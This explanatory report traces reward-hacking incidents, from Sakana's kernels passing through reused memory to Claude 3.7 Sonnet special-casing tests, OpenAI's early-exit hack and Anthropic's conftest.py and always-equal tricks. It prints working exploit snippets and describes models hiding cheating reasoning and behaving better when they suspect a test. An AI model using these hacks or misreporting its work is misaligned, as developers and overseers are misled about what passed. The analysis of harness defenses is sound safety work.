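The exploit depends on how PyTorch manages memory. When a program no longer needs an array, PyTorch marks its memory as free but does not erase the numbers in it. If the program then requests an "empty" array of the same size, it may receive the same memory, with the old numbers still there.

Take a task that multiplies two lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal:

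- A = [[1, 0], [2, 3]]
- B = [[4, 0], [1, 5]]

The evaluation could then go like this:

1. PyTorch calculates the reference answer. It multiplies A by B and writes the product, [[4, 0], [11, 15]], to one block of memory.
2. PyTorch sets everything above the diagonal to zero and writes the result to a second block. The product already had a zero there, so both blocks now contain the right answer.
3. The scoring code keeps the second block for the comparison. PyTorch marks the first block as free.
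4. The new kernel's code requests an empty two-by-two array for its output and receives the first block.
5. The kernel writes nothing to the array and returns it.
6. The scoring code compares the two blocks, finds no difference and marks the kernel as correct.

The timer isn't at fault here. It correctly records that the kernel finished almost immediately.

Random inputs are a good defense against special-casing, because a kernel can't store answers for inputs that haven't been generated yet. They don't help against memory reuse, because PyTorch calculates a new reference answer for each set of inputs, and the kernel receives that answer through the reused memory. Increasing the number of random tests from five to a hundred would therefore make no difference.

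Other defenses would have worked and take little effort. The scoring code could run the new kernel before PyTorch, when there is no answer in memory to reuse. It could also fill the free memory with meaningless numbers before running the kernel, or check whether the reported speed is physically possible.

### The physical-limit check

Later in 2025, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab published a worked example of this last check in *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark. The example multiplies two 4096×4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100.

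Each entry of the result requires 4096 multiplications and about as many additions, and there are 4096 × 4096 entries. The total is therefore

2 × 4096³ ≈ 137 billion operations.

According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can do at most about 990 trillion of these operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least

137 billion / 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.138 milliseconds.

The processor must also read both matrices from memory and write the result. Moving this data, about 96 megabytes, takes at least 0.029 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The transfer can overlap with the arithmetic, so the minimum total time is the longer of the two, 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish faster than that, either it isn't doing the full multiplication or the measurement is wrong.

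By the same calculation, if PyTorch did this multiplication in 0.2 milliseconds, the best possible kernel would be about 1.45 times faster. A 100-fold speedup would mean finishing in 0.002 milliseconds, about 70 times faster than the hardware allows. Anyone with the processor's specifications could have done this arithmetic before Sakana's announcement.

However, an enormous speedup can be real. To multiply by a diagonal matrix, KernelBench's PyTorch code builds the full matrix, including all its zeros, and does the full multiplication. A kernel can skip the zeros and scale each row of the other matrix, which for 4096×4096 matrices takes about 17 million multiplications instead of 137 billion operations. Ouyang and colleagues found such a kernel, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and measured a genuine 13-fold speedup on a different processor. Sakana's 57-fold speedup on the same kind of task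 could therefore be real. The limit has to be based on the least work the task requires, which may be far less than PyTorch does.

Sakana's largest speedup, up to 128x, was on a task whose correct answer is always zero, apart from rounding errors. The task applies a convolution, then a group normalization, and then averages almost everything. At its default settings, group normalization shifts each group of numbers so that its average is zero, which makes the final average zero too. A kernel could therefore skip the whole calculation, return zeros, and be right every time. Whether or not Sakana's kernel did this, a large speedup on such a task is weak evidence of the agent's skill at writing kernels.

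### What KernelBench's creators had written

Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created *KernelBench*, did not warn that the benchmark could be gamed before Sakana's launch. In its December 2024 launch post, the lab recommended GPU programming as a good task for agents and reinforcement learning, partly because it has "strong verification mechanisms". It said it allowed differences of up to 0.01 between the outputs, a generous margin, so that kernels could use lower precision or a different method.

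The KernelBench paper, which came out days before Sakana's announcement, calls its tasks "automatically verifiable". Ouyang and colleagues noted that no general procedure can prove two programs equivalent and suggested formal verification as future work. But they thought random inputs would expose errors in "memory handling with high probability".

They supported this with an experiment on 100 generated kernels. Fifty passed all five random tests, and the same 50 also passed 100 tests. Every kernel that ran but gave wrong values failed every test. Five tests were therefore enough to catch ordinary mistakes, but the experiment could not have revealed memory reuse, because a kernel that copies the reference answer would also pass all 100.

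Ouyang and colleagues were thinking about poorly written kernels, which was reasonable because the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20 percent of tasks on average, and many kernels failed to compile or crashed. They also examined some of the unusually fast kernels, including the one for diagonal matrices, and found real improvements. Still, neither document mentions the hack or its general type.

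### METR's report, six days earlier

METR had already seen the same fault on the same benchmark. Its *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (February 14, 2025) tested how well agents could speed up AI software. It used a modified version of KernelBench and gave most models 300 attempts at each task.

METR first removed 45 of the 250 tasks. Some had outputs that always fell between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors could decide whether a kernel counted as correct. With a permitted difference of 0.01, a kernel could also pass these tasks by returning zeros. Others had outputs that hardly changed when the random inputs changed, and METR removed these because an agent could cheat by storing an earlier output and returning it. One of its examples is the average of a softmax. A softmax turns a list of n numbers into shares that add up to 1, so the average share is always 1/n.

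METR then filtered out 17 solutions that used CUDA streams, which are separate queues of work on the same processor. If the timer follows one queue while the kernel runs in another, the timer can stop before the kernel finishes. Earlier lists had not included this way of making slow code look fast.

METR's researchers also inspected solutions by hand. They looked into one because it was "way too fast", and removed it. They believed that its empty array had received the memory used by the reference solution, which gave it the answer "for free". The same fault embarrassed Sakana the following week.

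METR's remaining results also suggested what speedups were plausible. The best kernel from any model for each task gave an average speedup of about 2x, and the highest on any task was 30x. Sakana's agent made far fewer attempts per task but reported several speedups above 50x.

Sakana's paper cites METR's report. Lange and colleagues note that METR had removed "trivial or abnormal examples" and say they kept the KernelBench tasks unchanged to make it easier to compare with the original results. They also criticize METR for reporting average speedups, which they thought made the results hard to assess.

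### Whether Sakana should have known

METR's report described the specific behavior on February 14, but many of Sakana's runs had probably finished by then. If so, only older documents can count toward the grade for the runs. The closest case in those documents is GenProg, which deleted the file containing the trusted output. Sakana's kernels reused a copy of the trusted output instead, so the fairest grade is "named as a category". The grade for Sakana's decision to publish is "named as a specific behavior", because METR's report had been public for six days by then.

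It's unclear when Sakana's team read it. The public copy of the paper carries the launch date but thanks main_horse for help that came after the launch, so Sakana must have revised it. The passages about METR may be original or added later, and so may the statement that the team "sanity-check" their top kernels for accuracy and for exploitative code. If the team did these checks before the launch, the checks failed.

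Sakana may even have seen this hack before the launch. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Gareth Halfacree's article for the electronics site Hackster, reports that Sakana had thrown out some early results after discovering that the agent reused results from an earlier PyTorch run. This report is in the article's main text, which predates an update of February 24. The article still presents the 57-fold speedup as the company's claim. It does not date the discovery, so Sakana may have made it only after users complained. But if it came before the launch, the team had removed the instances it noticed and published others of the same kind.

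Robert Lange and Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, co-wrote the paper and had also worked on The AI Scientist. They knew from experience that an agent might change the conditions of its own experiment.

Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page of mostly Japanese reactions, includes a post by a user named kyo_takano, who thought the fault was detectable only after the fact and certainly not deliberate. The user argued that the scoring code had used matching outputs as a stand-in for matching calculations, and that unexpected behavior by the kernel had let an earlier result pass the check. On the same page, the AI researcher Shane Gu complained that Sakana announced big results without doing even intuitive tests.

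The two views are compatible. METR also detected the fault only after a kernel had exploited it, so kyo_takano may be right that it was hard to prevent. But METR detected it before publishing, and a 150-fold speedup gave Sakana an equally good reason to look.

### The apology and the revised benchmark

Sakana's explanations changed over a few days. The milder one, probably written first, is in the revised paper. Lange and colleagues write there that the exploit let the agent avoid the correctness check in "a small percentage of cases", and that they have since fixed the scoring code. In its public statement of February 22, the company instead writes "a number of cases" and adds that the agent could find other new exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It claims to have closed "many" of the loopholes, apologizes for the oversight and promises another revision.

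Sakana has not reported how many of its 17,481 "correct" kernels relied on an exploit. Ha told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results put the real gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times, according to Techmeme's summary, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. The original median speedup of 1.34 times falls in this range, so the typical result may have been roughly right.

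Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, treated the episode lightly in issue 401 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025). He put it under "fun stuff" and wrote that the agent had in effect marked its own homework. He still expected at least one kernel from this kind of automated search to be widely used by the end of the year.

The promised revision is *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which now appears on the original announcement's web page. It introduces a benchmark, robust-kbench, because existing ones have "exploitable loopholes" and test kernels under too few conditions. Robust-kbench varies those conditions and also covers the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to adjust a model. To save time, the agent now uses language models to check kernels for errors before running them on the processor. The summary claims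 the new kernels outperform PyTorch in practical applications, but it no longer mentions speedups of 10 to 100 times.

### KernelBench's list of hacks

KernelBench's creators also learned from the benchmark's users. Their v0.1 update thanked METR and Sakana, among others, and listed four common hacks, two of which were already in METR's February 14 report.

| Hack | Why it scores | Exposed by the physical-limit check? | In METR's report? |
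|---|---|---|---|
| Calling PyTorch or an Nvidia library instead of writing a kernel | The library produces the right output | no | no |
| Writing a kernel but never using it | Other code produces the right output | no | no |
| Doing nothing and returning reused memory | The memory contains the reference answer | usually | yes |
| Timing errors, such as running the kernel in a different stream from the timer | The timer stops too early | only if the recorded time is below the limit | yes |

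The first row is open to dispute because it depends on what the designers wanted. Sakana's paper presents a translation of ResNet18, an image-recognition network, as a detailed example of the agent's work. Apart from some parameter-handling code, the translation consists almost entirely of calls to PyTorch's own operations from another programming language. A later version added a custom kernel that merged two small steps, and the speedup reached about 1.4. By the standard of the v0.1 list, the first translation is a hack. But KernelBench's original instructions gave models "complete freedom" to choose which operations to replace, and METR accepted solutions in plain PyTorch.

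The v0.1 update also made many tasks larger. On an H100, dozens had finished in a few millionths of a second, so the time needed to start a kernel could hide any difference in quality. One of the simplest tasks, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The larger tasks also make it easier to spot kernels that do no work. If such a kernel took 0.005 milliseconds to return, its speedup would be a believable 2.6x on the old task but almost 1,400x on the new one.

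The researchers also added an option to draw random inputs from a wider range of distributions, which can expose kernels that work only for typical numbers. Like the original random tests, this option does not protect against memory reuse.

The Stanford group did not expect these changes to stop all exploits. They wrote that when they fixed one, new ones appeared that were often harder to detect, and they called designing a cheat-resistant score an open problem. They advised anyone using the benchmark to run all the automatic checks and then carefully inspect the highest-scoring kernels, as METR had done in February.

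## Claude 3.7 Sonnet: returning the answers the unit tests expect (February 2025)

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, four days after Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer. Anthropic admits in the "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests" section of its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* that the model sometimes passed unit tests by special-casing.

Anthropic traced the special-casing to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. So, unlike Sakana's agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had learned the behavior in training, and it continued when people used the model.

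Training could have this effect because hard-coded answers that pass the tests earn the same reward as a real solution. Suppose a model tries a hard problem 20 times, solves it once, hard-codes the expected answers twice and fails the other 17 times. Training would then reinforce hard-coding twice as often as solving the problem.

### What Anthropic reported

The behavior appeared when the model worked as an agent in tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The model most often returned the expected values directly, but it also edited tests to match its code's output. It usually started by trying several general solutions, running the tests and debugging. It added special cases only after repeated failures, for the tests that still failed.

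Anthropic says the model was more likely to write special cases that return the answers the tests expect when it could not find a complete solution, when the tests contradicted each other, or when unusual inputs did not fit a general rule. The model often, but not always, labeled the special case in a comment.

For example, a developer might ask for a function that gives the number of days in February, with four tests:

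| Year | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 28 |
| 2024 | 29 |
| 2000 | 29 |
| 1900 | 29 |

The last test is wrong. A century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so February 1900 had 28 days. A correct function will fail this test however many times the agent rewrites it. The agent might eventually write:

```python
import calendar

def days_in_february(year):
    if year == 1900:  # special case for test 4
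        return 29
    return 29 if calendar.isleap(year) else 28
```

All four tests now pass, but the function is wrong for 1900. It is right for every other year, so tests on other years would not expose the hack, though anyone who read the code would see it at once. The agent should have left the test failing and told the developer about the mistake.

According to Anthropic, user testing missed the behavior because it was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after several failed attempts. Anthropic also ran classifiers, which were language models instructed to look for worrying reasoning, on 9,833 conversations and found no reward hacking. The prompts were randomly selected from a varied collection, and few of them are likely to have involved a long series of failing tests.

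Other automated classifiers detected the pattern in training transcripts. Anthropic then changed the training process and said the changes "significantly reduced" the behavior in typical use but were a partial fix. It advised developers to add an instruction asking for general solutions, and suggested watching for repeated cycles of editing and testing one file, comments that mention particular tests, and unexpected changes to test files.

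The card gives no rates, only the word "occasionally". Figures Anthropic published three months later suggest that this understates how often the model hacked on hard problems. In one training environment, Anthropic's classifier judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had hacked 54 percent of the time.

### Whether anyone had foreseen it

Researchers had already described the mechanism in GenProg and in Ofria's digital organisms, but neither involved a language model. The closest precedent that involved one is MLE-bench, which OpenAI published four months before Anthropic's release and which bans hand-written predictions. The safer grade for special-casing is "named as a mechanism", because an MLE-bench agent breaking that rule would be filling in a list of answers, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet was writing programs that only appeared to compute them. Someone who considers hand-written predictions and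 hard-coded outputs the same act could grade it "named as a specific behavior".

In June 2024, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a paper by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that a language model trained on a series of gameable tasks sometimes edited the code that computed its reward. That is a more drastic hack than special-casing. A reader could infer the milder hack from this result, but the paper did not draw that inference.

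The system card also describes an experiment in which researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with and without a clue to the answer. They kept the cases where the clue changed the model's answer to the one it pointed to, and counted how often the model acknowledged the clue in its written reasoning. One kind of clue was a snippet of validation code that contained the answer. The score for that clue was 0.00 on both sets of questions, meaning the model used the leaked answer without acknowledging it. Anthropic was therefore thinking about answers leaking from scoring code before the release, but the experiment did not measure how often the model would look for such leaks while coding.

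There is no sign that Anthropic tested for special-casing before it trained the model. Anthropic credits the discovery to its "broader safety monitoring framework". Its list of worrying kinds of reasoning includes reward hacking, but it wrote that list after an early look at the model's reasoning, in which it says it had already found some reward hacking. The entry may therefore record something the team had seen, not something it expected. According to the next system card, Anthropic developed "new evaluations" in response to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that it had no dedicated test before.

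The behavior therefore does not count as "guarded against", but Anthropic's general monitoring did catch the problem before release, and Anthropic disclosed it on release day.

### The impossible tasks

By May 2025 Anthropic had developed a set of tests for this behavior. The reward hacking chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 defines reward hacking as maximizing reward in a way that "technically satisfies the rules of the task" but violates the task's purpose, and gives hard-coding and special-casing as examples. NIST's definition is broader and also includes breaking a stated rule.

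Anthropic ran the new tests throughout training as an early warning. It also fixed weaknesses in its training environments, made their instructions match the reward more closely, and trained human reviewers to spot hacks.

One test used difficult coding problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown some tendency to cheat. Anthropic confirmed that each problem had a reasonable honest solution, then measured hacking with a classifier that examined the model's solutions and with tests hidden from the model.

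In another test, Anthropic wrote requests like those of real Claude Code users but made each one essentially unsolvable, for instance by putting a bug in a test or leaving out software the task needed. It did not tell the model that the tasks were unsolvable. The model worked in a sandbox that allowed every action, and a classifier judged whether it had hacked. In a second version, Anthropic added instructions not to hard-code test cases and to say so if the task was unreasonable or a test was wrong.

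| Model | Selected problems, by classifier | Selected problems, by hidden tests | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44% | 23% | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 12% | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9% | 13% | 51% | 19% |

The figures for the selected problems exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic chose problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cheated, so almost any other model would look better on them. The impossible tasks are a fairer comparison, since nothing suggests that Anthropic selected them this way. Without the instruction, the rate on these tasks fell from 78 to 51 percent, a much smaller drop than on the selected problems.

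The two measures on the selected problems also differ. The classifier flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost twice as often as the hidden tests did, but the hidden tests gave the higher rate for the newer models. This is probably both because hidden tests can miss a special case like the one for February 1900 and because a genuine solution with a bug can fail them.

The instruction had no useful effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on impossible tasks, where the incentive to cheat was strongest. Anthropic had recommended a similar instruction to developers in February, and such an instruction may have helped on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution exists.

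Anthropic originally published 5 percent for Opus 4 and 10 percent for Sonnet 4 in the last column. It gave the correct numbers in August 2025, in an addendum on Claude Opus 4.1, and corrected the original card on September 2. The correction reverses the order of the two models, but the caption under the corrected table still has Opus 4 as the best performer, with a more than ninefold reduction. Opus 4's reduction is about 2.7-fold, and Sonnet 4's is about sevenfold.

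### One broken test, four responses

Anthropic published transcripts from one impossible task, a function for calculating integrals. The fourth test expected 0.152621 where the right answer is about 0.8427.

With the short request, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct function, could not work out why a test failed, and hard-coded the answers to all four tests, including the three that were sound. With the longer request, it hard-coded only the fourth answer. Its closing message mentioned special cases for the tests but described the solution as "reasonably general".

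Opus 4 also added a special case when it got the short request. It multiplied the correct answer by the ratio of the wrong value to the right one and told the user that the test seemed to be wrong. With the longer request, it left the test failing and reported the error.

The 51 percent for Opus 4 probably includes disclosed hacks like this one. Such hacks would be fairly harmless to a developer who reads the agent's message, but they would still mislead one who checks only whether the tests pass.

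Some of Opus 4's other hacks were more elaborate. In one task, a test expected an error for a version number that was valid. The model's code checked the names of the functions then running and raised the error only if that test's name was among them. In another task, the model built an object that returned ready-made output to the test. Anthropic says the newer models used hacks similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but much less often.

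### Public benchmarks for the same behavior

In October 2025 Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published *ImpossibleBench*, which applies the same idea to public benchmarks. They changed the tests for tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. One version altered a single expected result, and another added a test that conflicted with an existing one. An agent that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so the pass rate is the cheating rate and measuring it requires no classifier.

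OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected test result had been altered. Some agents edited the tests or wrote special cases for them. Others changed how values were compared so that a wrong answer would count as equal to the expected one. Some wrote functions that kept track of earlier calls and gave a different answer the second time, which can satisfy two tests that require different outputs for the same input. Hiding the tests from the agents nearly eliminated the cheating, but it also made them worse at the original, solvable tasks.

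The following month, in *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built an environment from LiveCodeBench problems in which agents could easily hard-code answers or edit the test files. They reviewed solutions by hand and compared three ways of detecting these hacks: hidden tests, a language model that judged the code, and a check for edited test files. The language model was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. That fits the February example, where the hack is easy to see in the code but barely affects the results.

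A model that scores low on one of these benchmarks may not score low on another. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents longer tasks with available shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from nearby data or tampering with functions used in the evaluation. The 13 models tested took shortcuts at rates ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These rates are far below those on impossible tasks, and the most likely reason is that agents can complete this benchmark's tasks without cheating.

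### Cheating rates in late 2026

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The reports drew on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat "to complete ordinary tasks", averaged over 25 scenarios.

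The test covers more than coding. Its scenarios come from 11 environments, and cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

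| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

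The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is doubtful. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too wide to be due to sampling error. However, the worst score belongs to an older Google model, and Google's Gemini 4 models all scored below 20 percent.

Other experiments from the same period found much more cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. These rates don't contradict Gray Swan's, because telling agents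 that passing the tests is enough arguably invites them to cheat. But real users often give agents much the same impression.

### What a low rate says about other hacks

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. A low score on them is better evidence than a low score on a test that the developer ran throughout training, as Anthropic did with its impossible tasks. It suggests that the improvement extends to new examples of the kinds of cheating Gray Swan thought to include, but it is harder to say whether it extends to other kinds.

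The most direct evidence is small and comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), by a researcher at Goodhart Labs. The researcher ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of tasks with planted opportunities to cheat. It cheated in about 10 percent of runs, nearly all of them in two environments, while Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30 percent. The researcher then tried a task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The task's scoring had flaws that nobody had planted, and the researcher raised the target score so that the model could not reach it easily. Fable 5.2 cheated by moving much of the work outside the part of the program being measured and tailoring its code to the evaluation data.

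The model may also have recognized the planted tests as tests. In one environment where it did cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, and the cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice calls these results, which took a couple of days' work, very tentative, and one flawed task cannot show how often the model cheats in general.

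Anthropic's own measurements support this. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a sibling of Fable 5.2, a judge model found signs that awareness of being tested had affected a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says little about which way that awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much. The audits are not coding tests, but a model that behaves better when it suspects a test would have a low rate of reward hacking on any benchmark it recognizes.

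These findings suggest that a lower rate on a listed behavior is fairly weak evidence about unlisted ones. It shows that developers can train a model to do a particular thing less often, and perhaps some closely related things. It would be stronger evidence if the tests looked like ordinary work and their flaws were accidental.

Instructions raise the same difficulty, because they usually name the behavior they forbid. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability" with a chess engine available. The model used the engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model did not use the engine in any of five attempts. Hoang thinks the original wording was ambiguous enough that using the engine may not have been cheating. Efroni (2026),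 in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested whether instructions also work against hacks they do not mention by planting detectable exploits in command-line tasks and varying how much the prompt revealed about them.

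## OpenAI's training run: passing by preventing the tests from running (March 2025)

In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a model it was training had learned to pass coding tasks by ending the program early or skipping the tests. The model got credit without the tests running, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special cases had produced the answers the tests expected.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described the episode in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. It involved an unreleased reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. An older model, GPT-4o, oversaw the training, and the new model wrote in its reasoning that it was reward hacking, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI study says punishing AI models for lying doesn't help*. Baker and colleagues also found that penalizing such statements can teach a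 model to hide them and keep cheating.

The researchers wrote in a blog post, quoted in Futurism's *Preeminent Prevaricators*, that more capable models had become "increasingly adept at exploiting flaws in their tasks". But ending a program early takes one line of code, and GenProg had already produced the same trick without any reasoning.

### How a test that never ran can count as a pass

The test harness is the part of the scoring code that starts the tests and collects their results. It is usually a separate program from the tests, so it needs a signal of whether they passed. The simplest signal is the exit code, where 0 means success.

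For the sorting task, the test file might look like this:

```python
from solution import sort_list

assert sort_list([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
assert sort_list([5, 4]) == [4, 5]
assert sort_list([2, 2, 1]) == [1, 2, 2]
```

If a comparison is false, "assert" stops the program with an error and the exit code is 1. If all three are true, the program reaches its last line and the exit code is 0. Now suppose the agent submits this:

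```python
import sys

def sort_list(x):
    sys.exit(0)
```

1. The harness starts the test file.
2. The first test calls the agent's function.
3. The function ends the whole program with exit code 0, before the comparison takes place.
4. The other two tests never start.
5. The harness reads the 0 and records a pass.

The harness checks only for a sign of failure, and no test ran long enough to produce one. The trick works because the agent's code runs in the same program as the tests and can stop them.

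An agent can also cause tests to be skipped. Test frameworks let programmers skip a test for good reasons, such as when it needs Windows and the machine runs Linux. In Python, a test counts as skipped if a particular kind of error occurs while it runs, and the agent's function can raise that error. The framework then reports three tests skipped and none failed, so a harness that counts only failures gives full marks.

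A similar mistake had led GenProg's harness to record crashes as passes, and Qi and colleagues published the code responsible. The Unix status number is 256 times the exit code, plus the number of the signal that killed the program, if there was one. The harness divided the status by 256, dropped the remainder and accepted the patch if the result was 0. It therefore rejected a patch that failed a test in the ordinary way (exit code 1, status 256, result 1) but accepted one that crashed with a memory error (signal 11, status 11, result 0).

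Conference slides by Qi and colleagues show an accepted PHP patch that does nothing but exit: `main(){ exit(0); }`. Of the 414 patches that GenProg's developers reported, 304 gave a wrong result on at least one of the tests used to accept them. RSRepair, a later tool from another research group, had the same fault because it reused GenProg's testing setup. Only 5 of its 75 patches for the image library libtiff gave the right output on every test.

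### What testers and OpenAI already knew

Programmers had long known that a test file can stop early by accident, and one defense is to declare the number of tests in advance. The Test Anything Protocol, a format in which each test reports "ok" or "not ok", has existed since 1988, according to its *TAP History*. *TAP13*, a specification of the protocol with text from 2007, describes the declared number as a "safeguard in case your test file dies silently". In one of its examples, a file declares six tests but reports only five results, and the harness lists the sixth as failed. Under this rule, the early exit in the sorting task would score zero out of three.

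The rule does not prevent tests from being skipped, because a skipped test still reports "ok". Another example in the specification declares five tests and skips four, and all five lines begin with "ok". Under the specification, the harness should display the number of skipped tests, which would help a person reading the output but would not change an automatic score that counts only failures. The format also assumes that the program's output is accurate. The harness reads whatever the program prints, so an agent's code could print the "ok" lines itself.

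OpenAI had published a stronger defense in 2021, in the harness for its HumanEval problems. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, publishes an adapted version. This version disables Python's ordinary exit and quit commands before running the model's code, and treats any attempt to exit as a failure. It records "passed" only after the whole test program has run to the end. If the code kills the program by some lower-level route, the harness receives no result and records a time-out.

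According to a comment in the file, these precautions keep generated code "from interfering with the test". Its examples of interference are killing other processes, deleting files and running "fork bombs", which are programs that keep copying themselves. The AI Scientist's relaunching script behaved much like a fork bomb in 2024, so this example would raise the grade for that behavior from category to mechanism.

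The fairest grade for early exit is "named as a mechanism". Qi and colleagues had described it in full, though for a system that made blind edits. HumanEval's harness comes close to the next grade, a specific behavior, because it was built for code written by language models. However, its comment is about code that does damage and does not mention a model passing by quitting. Skipping deserves only "named as a category", because the testing specification states that skipped tests count as "ok" but does not mention that anyone might exploit this.

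OpenAI's training setup gave credit for both hacks, so it had no effective guard against either. About four years earlier, OpenAI had released the HumanEval harness, which would not have counted either hack as a pass, assuming Hugging Face kept the original logic. The training tasks may have needed a different harness, because HumanEval's was designed for single functions. But its main precaution, recording a pass only after the tests have finished, would work for almost any program.

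### Anthropic's three hacks

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which they deliberately taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks where the cheats worked. A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, rebuilt the experiment with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, list the three hacks:

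- exiting with code 0 before the tests make their comparisons
- returning an object that counts as equal to everything
- adding a file called conftest.py that changes the test report to "passed"

The second hack exploits the fact that Python lets programmers define what "equal" means for a new kind of object:

```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def sort_list(x):
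    return AlwaysEqual()
```

All three sorting tests run to the end, and every comparison is true. The third hack relies on pytest, a widely used Python testing tool, which automatically loads any conftest.py file in the working folder. Programmers use this file to customize their tests, and code in it can change a test's result after the test has run.

These hacks need different defenses. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, built a strict evaluator that blocks all three of Anthropic's. It runs without pytest, calls the agent's function in a separate process, converts the returned value to text and compares the text with the expected answer. From the way each defense works, one can tell which hacks it would stop:

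| Hack | Declared number of tests | HumanEval's harness | Strict evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exiting early | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Skipping the tests | not stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Object equal to everything | not stopped | not stopped | stopped |
| Altered test report | not stopped | stopped | stopped |

A team that responded to OpenAI's report by copying HumanEval's harness would therefore still have been vulnerable to one of the hacks on Anthropic's list.

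It is unclear where Anthropic got the list. Of the three hacks, only early exit also appears in OpenAI's report, and that trick was already ten years old in the program-repair literature. In October 2025, *ImpossibleBench* had described agents changing how values were compared, which is similar to the always-equal object. Anthropic could also have drawn on its own training runs. Golechha and colleagues took the three hacks from Anthropic, and so did Hu and colleagues, who call them "known hacking mechanisms". The evidence therefore supports the idea that hacks that surprised one laboratory were then listed by the next, but only from Anthropic onward. The step from OpenAI to Anthropic is only plausible.

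Anthropic's model learned to use the hacks in training, and afterward it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding. Golechha and colleagues saw some extreme examples of such misbehavior in their open models, but not consistently across models or tests.

### Teaching a model the list

Anthropic gave its model the list of hacks in two ways, and Golechha and colleagues copied both. In one, the instructions describe the hacks. In the other, the model first trains on invented articles, research papers and blog posts about the hacks, and the instructions don't mention them.

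For the first version, Golechha and colleagues told the models about the hacks and asked them not to use them. The tasks were difficult programming-contest problems. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5 percent of them, so honest attempts rarely earned a reward. All four models learned to cheat under most of the training settings. Hu and colleagues tried five sets of instructions, from requesting the hacks to prohibiting them, and found that prohibitions delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

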